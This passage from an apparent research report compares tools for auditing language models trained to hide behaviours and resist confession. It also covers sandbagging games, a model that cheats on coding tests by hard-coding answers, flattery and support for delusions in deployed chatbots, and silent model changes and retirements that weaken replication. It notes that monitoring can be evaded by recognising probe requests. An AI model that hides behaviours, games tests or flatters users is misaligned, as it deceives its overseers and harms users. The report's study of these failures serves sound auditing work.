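| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | yes |
| Prefilling, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% | on some APIs |
| User persona sampling, with the same help | 53.2% | not as standard |
| Completion of raw text outside the chat format, with the same help | 58.0% | not as standard |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | no |

No interpretability tool matched the best three black-box tools overall. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. Raw text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

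Text completion may do so well there because it works somewhat like a search of the training data. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when given raw text instead of a conversation. Text completion lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On those models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

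These experiments seriously weaken the claim that auditors need a model's internals to find hidden behaviour, but they don't establish that an ordinary API customer is well placed to find it. "Black-box" here means only that the tools don't read activations. Cywiński and colleagues point out that some of their methods need features that standard APIs lack, such as continuing a half-written user message. *Spilling the Beans* noted in 2025 that Anthropic's API accepted a prefilled answer and OpenAI's didn't. A customer limited to ordinary chat would succeed about one time in three (first row of the table).

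That row also makes the results look better than they are, since allowing ten guesses is lenient when someone has to act on the answer. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model and 25,000 tokens is a small budget, so a stronger investigator might have done better with every tool. All the main results come from one Llama model, and narrow training like this can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. If so, the interpretability tools did worse despite an artificial advantage.

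An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities should probably ask for fine-tuning access before access to activations. AISI's blue team could read activations from the start of its sandbagging game, but changed its mind about the model Cedar only after training it. Access to internals is more useful for explaining why a model behaved as it did, and the Sonnet 4.5 study is the best example.

### False alarms and unused evidence

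A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. If all the deceptive examples are long and all the honest ones short, the probe may learn to detect length. AISI's deception probes reacted to Baobab, an honest model that habitually uses double negatives. The feature for fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5 is active on false statements and made-up terms in general, so a probe built on it could easily misclassify a customer's question about a phishing email as a test.

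When the behaviour a probe is meant to detect is rare, most of its flags can be false. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones, so more than 95% of its flags would be false. Such a probe is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a flag is weak evidence against any particular model.

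Steering has a similar problem. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator then followed up on the false confessions instead of asking better questions.

Even accurate evidence may not help the investigator who receives it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Thinking of the right theory about a model's behaviour is harder than checking one. For example, one of their models cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found a good clue, features related to competitive programming, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

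Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. Without a second model to write the prompts, the tool did not raise the overall success rate. Other tools distracted the agent from methods that worked. With Petri's reports, the agent found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, because it spent its time on the problems those reports described.

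Internal tools sometimes helped much more than chat alone. With one model that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using only chat, in eight using a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But with help writing the prompts, it also found the bias in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text completion. A tool's score on a prepared test therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will help an investigation. An outsider asking for access should first try the whole procedure on an open model.

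### Inspecting a model without holding it

An evaluator can use these tools without a copy of the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a system that sends the experiment to the model. The researcher writes ordinary Python code with a library called NNsight, marking which activations to read or change and which results to keep. Before any of the code runs, NNsight turns it into a graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model, and sends the graph to a server.

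The server belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded and shares them among many users. The server runs the researcher's operations between the model's own and returns only the results the researcher marked to save. The same approach works for gradients and training loops, so a researcher could fit a probe to a model too large to run on their own machines.

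Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory spread over several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, which scored below 40% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. More capable open models were available by then, so developers' secrecy can't have been the only obstacle to studying stronger models.

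A company could use the same design to give evaluators what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access to a closed model. NDIF doesn't have to worry much about people copying the weights, because anyone can download the models it hosts. But a company would have to control what leaves the server, since Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model.

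Some experiments require very little data to leave the company's servers. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer, a transcript of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million activations, but an evaluator using a probe to score that transcript needs only the score. The probe could be fitted and run on the company's server, and the evaluator would receive only its scores. Suppressing a direction and counting misaligned answers would reveal even less about the weights. Such limits would hinder open-ended exploration most, because a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can't say in advance which results to return.

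No developer of a closed frontier model is known to give outsiders access to its activations or gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial APIs gave no such access, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no exception in January 2026. Outsiders also can't build a probe on an open model and apply it to a closed one, because the numbers in w fit the activations of only one model. An evaluator can share the method, but someone with access to the closed model's internals has to fit the probe again.

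## Silent changes to a model under the same name

The company decides what system responds to requests for a given model name, and customers have few ways to check. Yet an evaluator who collects forty runs over a month normally treats them all as tests of one model, and a group that repeats the test a year later under the same name assumes it is testing that model too.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if the company doesn't publicly link it to a named version and a date. The definition covers the whole deployed system, so a change can be silent even when the model's weights stay the same.

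### What can change

The simplest change is to point an alias at a different model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A company can also retrain a model without renaming it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

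Hosts can save money by storing each weight less precisely, a practice called quantization. Weights stored in 4 bits take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, but the rounding changes the model's output. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

The rest of the system can change too, including the provider's system prompt, the classifiers, the tools, the documents a model can search and the rules for routing requests between models. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

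The weights should stay the same under a snapshot name, but the company may still change the classifiers, which matter most in a dangerous-capability test. Suppose a model would succeed on 60% of cyber tasks without a filter, and the company tightens its filter to block 80% of runs instead of 50%. The observed success rate falls from 30% to 12%, although the name and the weights are the same.

### Variation in a model that hasn't changed

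Identical requests can also get different answers from an unchanged model, often even at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness of sampling.

Rounding causes the variation at zero temperature. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 101.

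A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab that traced the variation on a single processor to changing batch sizes. That work also proposed software whose results don't depend on the batch, which companies could use to remove this source of variation.

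The differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being changed this way, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of diverging somewhere.

Evaluators can mistake ordinary variation between runs for a silent change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suggest that Anthropic's infrastructure had changed, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could easily explain the failure. To show a real change, evaluators need enough samples from both dates to establish that the model's output probabilities have changed.

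### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of GPT-4's programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%. The study deliberately compared versions that OpenAI offered as separate snapshots, so Chishti and colleagues were mistaken when they later cited this as a fall "without any version change".

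The study also tested whether the models could identify prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Business Insider reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". When they tested composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

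Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. They also added a task of counting "happy numbers", which reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
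| Prime or composite, with only a yes or no | 59.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Counting happy numbers, with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4 did get worse on the balanced test. When asked to reason, the March version classified most primes and most composites correctly, which it would be unlikely to do by guessing. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to reason, and its average answer to the prime questions was 4 characters long, down from 638.

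Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that the study had measured behaviour rather than capability. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that fine-tuning can both bring out and suppress what a model can do, so its behaviour may change a lot while its capabilities stay about the same. In a later talk, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?* (2023), they concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

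This reading is convincing for the prime test, and probably for the programming test too. Chen and colleagues reported more formatting mistakes in the June code, and stray formatting can stop a program from running even if its logic is correct. The 52% and 10% are therefore poor measures of how well either version could program.

Given this dispute, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities who reuses old prompts and sees a lower score on a newer version needs to try new prompts before concluding that the newer model is less capable. Refusal rates can also change, in different directions for different models. According to *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, GPT-3.5 directly answered 2% of sensitive questions in March and 8% in June, while GPT-4 answered a smaller share in June than in March.

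### Serving faults and a reversal

A model can also get worse by accident. Chishti and colleagues summarise Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 while the API stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

An evaluator could easily miss a fault like the routing error. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 60% of tasks, but on 40% of those sent to the wrong server. If 16% of tasks are misrouted, the overall success rate falls to 56.8%. An evaluator would need about 3,700 runs from before the fault and 3,700 from during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

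Research on whether chatbots encourage delusions found a much larger change. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a trusting user with strange beliefs in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 opening prompts. A grader based on GPT-5 counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreement and referrals to outside help.

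One study ran the same prompts in August and October 2025. In August, the model behind "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour was more common than harmful behaviour. The results for GPT-4o stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing procedure caused the reversal.

Fourteen conversations per model are too few to estimate the size of the change precisely, but a complete reversal is hard to attribute to chance. Customers should have expected the model to change, because OpenAI described "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught", since researchers can avoid at least this problem by testing a dated snapshot.

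The team also found large differences between the API and ChatGPT at the same point in time. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI's documentation presents the two model names as matching. Possible reasons include different system prompts, filters and routing. A researcher who tests only the API may therefore draw wrong conclusions about ChatGPT even when neither has changed.

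### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether customers could match a company's published safety tests to the model they were using. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that sell access to their own models. The questions cover version names, change logs, retirement policies, safety evaluations and tools for reproducing results. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score.

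| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

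OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced its results, so outside evaluators can't tell from the card whether they are testing the same version.

Only Anthropic gets even partial credit for naming the snapshot it evaluated. It reports that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but a customer can't expect to reproduce those figures through the API.

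Even when an API returns an exact snapshot name, the customer has to trust the company to report it accurately. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to solving this problem. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, so a customer can request exactly the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

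The scorecard is a preprint, and one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently. The text also gives the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as both four and three, and it calls Cohere the highest scorer although the ranking puts OpenAI first. These errors don't affect the main finding that no company lets customers match responses to evaluations, which a single counterexample would disprove.

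Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log changes to system prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components, and disclose them within a fixed period. A dated note that a cyber filter had changed would let evaluators separate runs made before the change from those made after, even if the company kept the filter's details secret. Without such disclosure, outsiders have to look for changes themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

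### Comparing samples of answers

One way to detect a change is to collect answers to the same prompts on two dates and test whether they come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for this that needs only the text of the answers.

The evaluator first chooses a set of prompts and samples several answers to each on both dates. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

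MMD = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

Suppose a model answers a question "Yes" 80% of the time on the first date and 50% on the second, and otherwise answers "No". If each word counts as one token, two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two new answers match with probability 0.5, as do one old and one new answer. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the probabilities hadn't changed.

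The MMD between two samples is rarely zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large it could be by chance. A permutation test pools all the answers, randomly divides them into two groups and recalculates the MMD, typically many hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the distribution has changed.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their output). With ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alteration. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code by examining its continuations of Wikipedia articles, so an evaluator may be able to notice a change without knowing which subject it concerned.

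They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model on a particular host) that served Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The team released its software and a large set of model outputs.

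Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights, so they can't use the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025), which compares each API answer with about 100 answers from a copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. They have to compare new answers with an earlier sample from the same API. An evaluator who begins collecting answers only after suspecting a change has no earlier sample to use.

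### Tracking log-probabilities

Where an API returns log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues can detect changes far more cheaply. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. After repeating this several times in each period, they calculate

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before and −0.7, −1.4 and −2.7 after, S is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. If a token is missing from a response, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that response. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce so large a value.

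The team compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Prompts per sample | AUC | Cost of one sample an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with the MMD | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
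| Tracking log-probabilities | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for the algebra test and log-probability tracking overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy is uncertain, but their costs differ greatly. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were worse at detecting small adapters, which alter the model much less.

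The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Running a test with a 5% false alarm rate every hour on a model that never changed would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so they set a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

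The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open models, so this doesn't show that their hosts are less careful than companies with closed ones. The team found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that is compatible with up to about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year, and the strict rule would have missed small changes.

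None of the providers confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly.

### What a detected change leaves unexplained

Neither method identifies the cause of a change. New weights, lower precision and different hardware can all shift the output, and some shifts are trivial. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

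A detected change also doesn't show whether the model became more or less capable. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and differences in accuracy on programming problems. Two models can fail the same problems in completely different ways, which gives a large MMD and no difference in accuracy.

Monitoring can also miss real changes. A new filter for biology questions would probably leave the response to "x" unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a company could recognise monitoring requests and keep its answers to them constant, although being discovered would be embarrassing. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, so its customers have to compare whole answers, which is less sensitive and costs more.

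Reasoning can also hide changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and obedience looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. The finding comes from one small model, but it is a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off where an API allows it.

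### The record to keep

An evaluator can prepare for silent changes by running a fixed set of control prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. Some should be ordinary questions, and others close to the subjects the filters block. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023, and Kaplan reports that answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

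If a study compares two models or two prompts, the evaluator should alternate between them so that a change to the filters halfway through affects both sides of the comparison.

| What to save | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|
| The model name in the request, the name in the response and any system fingerprint | whether an alias moved or a different model answered |
| The time of every request | which runs came before a change |
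| The complete request, with the system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and other settings | whether the evaluator's own changes explain the difference |
| The complete response, with its stop reason and token counts | whether blocks became more common or answers became shorter |
| The host and the account | whether two groups used the same service |
| Dated copies of the change log, model page and system card | what the company had disclosed at the time |
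| All answers to the control prompts | whether the output changed during the test |

Evaluators can sometimes recover old documentation from the Internet Archive, as Abraham and Bucknall did. For a closed model, they can't recover control answers they never collected, so they should start collecting them before the first scored run.

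## Model retirement and replication

Good records can show that a model has changed, but they can't bring it back after the company switches it off. Many recent hosted models have lasted little more than a year, and some only a few months.

### Which claims need the old model

Exact replication repeats a study on the same model, with the same prompts, tools and settings. Running the study on a newer model tests instead whether the finding still holds.

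Suppose one group reports that a model broke into a test server in 6 of 40 attempts, and a second group gets 0 of 40. If both groups had the same underlying success rate, all six successes would fall in one group less than 3% of the time. If both tested the same snapshot, the second result is a good reason to look for an error in the first study, a difference in setup or a changed filter. If the second group tested a successor model, the successor may behave differently, so its result doesn't make the original any more or less credible.

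Resolving a dispute about an old measurement requires access to the old model. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the claim that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise primes only because OpenAI still sold access to both versions. Nobody can run that check through OpenAI's API today.

Supporting claims about trends also often requires access to the older model. Scores on long tasks depend heavily on the token budget, so if a researcher has a 2025 model's score at a small budget and a 2026 model's score at a large one, they can't tell how much of the difference is progress. A fair comparison requires rerunning the older model with the larger budget, which is impossible once that model has been retired.

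Retirement also means that nobody can follow up on a negative result by running more attempts or trying a better prompt. Zero successes in 40 attempts, for example, leaves an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate, and that bound can't be tightened after the shutdown.

Retiring a model has little effect on other claims. Anyone can check a working exploit or a Lean proof without the model that wrote it. A claim about what customers can do with AI today has to be tested on a model that is on sale today. A retired closed model is of little use to an ordinary attacker, although its developer or a thief with the weights could still run it. General claims, such as that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on other tasks, are more convincing if they hold on several models, so it is useful to test them on a newer one.

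### How much notice companies give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its chat and Codex models. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). Google promises "advance notice" but sets no minimum, and it lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates (*Gemini deprecations*).

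| Model | Company | Notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6 months | they fail |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 3 months | they fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 60 days | they fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 29 days | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 14 days | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 11 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answers |

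The three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own rule. Neither model resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI gives as examples, so the notice period should have been six months unless OpenAI was relying on its safety and compliance exception.

Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced in 2026. However, it publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which for recent releases is a year after launch. A group that starts work on Claude Opus 5.5 can plan on access until at least 22 September 2027, although Anthropic calls these dates tentative.

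Google's models are the hardest to plan around. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, it announced that it had deprecated the model and was already redirecting requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 15 December, Google will start redirecting requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, nine weeks after Argon's release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements.

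Rerouting is convenient for businesses because their software keeps working, but it is worse for a replication than an error message. A script that requests Argon in January will finish and return plausible answers from Carbon, and a researcher who doesn't check which model answered may report a failed replication when Argon was never retested. Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so an output limit that was adequate for Argon could also cut off some of Carbon's answers.

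New groups can lose access to a model before its official retirement date. On 18 September, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, while saying that the models weren't deprecated. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later. Google also blocks new access to every stable model on its cloud platform one month before retirement. The people best placed to check a result independently have often never used the model, so these rules exclude them first.

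An old script can also break while the model it uses is still available. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and a related setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include them now return an error. Researchers replicating a study need to record the API version as well as the model name.

### What readers can still rerun

The GPT-5 snapshot dates from 7 August 2025. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it will shut the snapshot down on 11 December, about sixteen months after release. This schedule is fairly generous by current standards, but publishing an academic paper can easily take that long. Suppose a group began testing GPT-5 in January 2026, submitted a paper in May, and reviewers asked for another experiment in October. The group would have about two months to run it, and the snapshot might be gone before readers of the published paper could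 try to replicate the results.

Readers had less time to replicate the study of chatbots and delusions by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in August and October 2025 and published in 2026. OpenAI scheduled the alias to close on 23 July 2026, according to an email reproduced in the forum discussion *Deprecation notice*, which left less than seven months from publication. Even during that period, readers could not have repeated the August test, because the alias had apparently moved to a different model by October. Readers can still give the same opening prompts to a newer model, which would show whether that model encourages delusions but not whether the 2025 results were right.

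Other studies in this field face the same problem:

| Study | Model it tested | End of service on the developer's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, forecasts of rare harmful answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 |
| Jones and colleagues, same forecasts | Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues, changes in GPT-4 | March 2023 snapshot | 26 March 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues, changes in GPT-4 | June 2023 snapshot | 23 October 2026 |
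| METR, time horizon and sandbagging | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic, suppressing awareness of tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| METR, risk assessment of GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment | fine-tuned GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |

The date for the March 2023 snapshot comes from a list that a customer compiled in the same forum discussion. The customer warned that some of OpenAI's announcements were ambiguous. Dates can also change, as with one text-to-speech model that the email listed for shutdown in July and OpenAI now lists for January 2027.

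A shutdown can remove the model used for grading as well as the model under test. METR's check of GPT-5 for sandbagging relied on o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down in October 2026. Apollo's grader for evaluation awareness used o3, which shuts down with GPT-5 in December. A later group that scores new transcripts with a new grader won't know whether a different result comes from the model or the grader. The group can partly correct for this by running the new grader on the old transcripts, if the original team saved them.

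OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including the Evals dashboard, the related API and their graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with customers' reusable stored prompts. Anyone who kept the only copy of a test in these tools needed to export it.

### Three days' notice for code-davinci-002

Today's notice periods are much longer than the three days researchers got in March 2023. On 20 March, OpenAI told users that it would shut down its Codex models, which it had trained to write computer code, on 23 March. Researchers had widely used the strongest of these models, code-davinci-002, to study language models in general.

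Narayanan and Kapoor objected that hundreds of papers would become impossible to reproduce independently. After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex through its researcher access programme. This concession showed that a company could retire a model for ordinary customers and still let researchers use it. But OpenAI offered this access only after a public complaint, and each researcher needed the company to approve an application.

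In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that most did not offer sufficiently clear or stable model versions, which hindered reproducible research.

### Copies on other platforms

A model can remain available from another company after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. They also report a longer gap for Cohere's command-r-03-2024, whose end date on Bedrock was eleven months after Cohere retired it. Both Bedrock dates were probably scheduled, so these figures describe planned availability.

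Researchers who find a model missing from one host should check others, because even a single developer can have different retirement schedules for the same model on different platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that Google's ordinary API had no shutdown date for that model, while its cloud platform listed 20 October 2026.

A copy of a model on another host may behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. If the model scores lower on a test of dangerous capabilities on the second host, the filters could be responsible. A replicator can look for such differences by comparing the original study's control answers with new ones from the second host.

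### Keeping old results usable

The easiest protection against a model's retirement is to save complete transcripts. Other researchers can then regrade answers, remove faulty tasks and check for runs that a filter stopped. For example, someone could strip the stray formatting from the programs in the 2023 study of GPT-4 and see how many would have run. Researchers can't learn from transcripts what a better prompt or a larger budget would have achieved. Saved copies of encrypted reasoning traces don't help either, because researchers can't read them. If the answers are hazardous, the team may have to share them privately with a few reviewers.

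Later researchers can rerun an open-weight baseline, which they can't do with transcripts. Suppose a team scores 30% with a closed model and 12% with an open-weight model on the same tasks. Two years later, another team gets 45% with a new closed model. If it also gets 12% with the original open-weight files, the tasks and scaffold probably work as they did before, and the rise from 30% to 45% probably reflects a more capable model. If the baseline now scores 24%, something in the setup has changed, and the comparison is unreliable. Running a baseline takes little extra work and is worthwhile in any study of a closed model, although it can't settle a dispute about the retired model itself.

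OpenAI says developers who ask its sales team may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This makes sense for a company whose product depends on an old model, but a university that needs a few hundred runs would be paying for far more than it uses. Several groups could share the cost if OpenAI allowed it.

Research access to selected old models is more promising. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it on the API by request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant access liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found its character compelling, and it makes no similar promise for other models. A programme designed for replication would instead start with the models behind influential safety claims.

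Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, safety risks from models that resist replacement, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Preserving the weights keeps later replication possible, but the promise gives outsiders no right to use them. Anthropic says only that it is exploring ways to keep some models public and hopes to make past models available again.

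Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in line with their number. This is a good reason not to run every old model continuously, but replication doesn't require continuous access. A company could load a retired model for one week a year and run experiments that researchers had submitted in advance. It would still have to maintain software that can run the model and provide staff to supervise the work, but it wouldn't need to reserve servers for the rest of the year.

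Restored weights would be enough to repeat most tests of what a model can do. Repeating a test of the deployed product would also require the old classifiers, system prompt and routing rules, which Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights doesn't mention.

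## Terms of service, account bans and legal risk

A company can also cut off one researcher while everyone else keeps using the model. API customers agree to terms of service that require them to follow a usage policy, which lists things they may not do with the model. Breaking the policy breaks the contract, so the company can close the account or, in principle, sue. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities often means doing things the policy forbids.

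### What the terms forbid

Usage policies prohibit requests for harmful content, including some legal content. To test whether a model can write a working exploit, an evaluator has to ask for one, and that request looks just like a criminal's.

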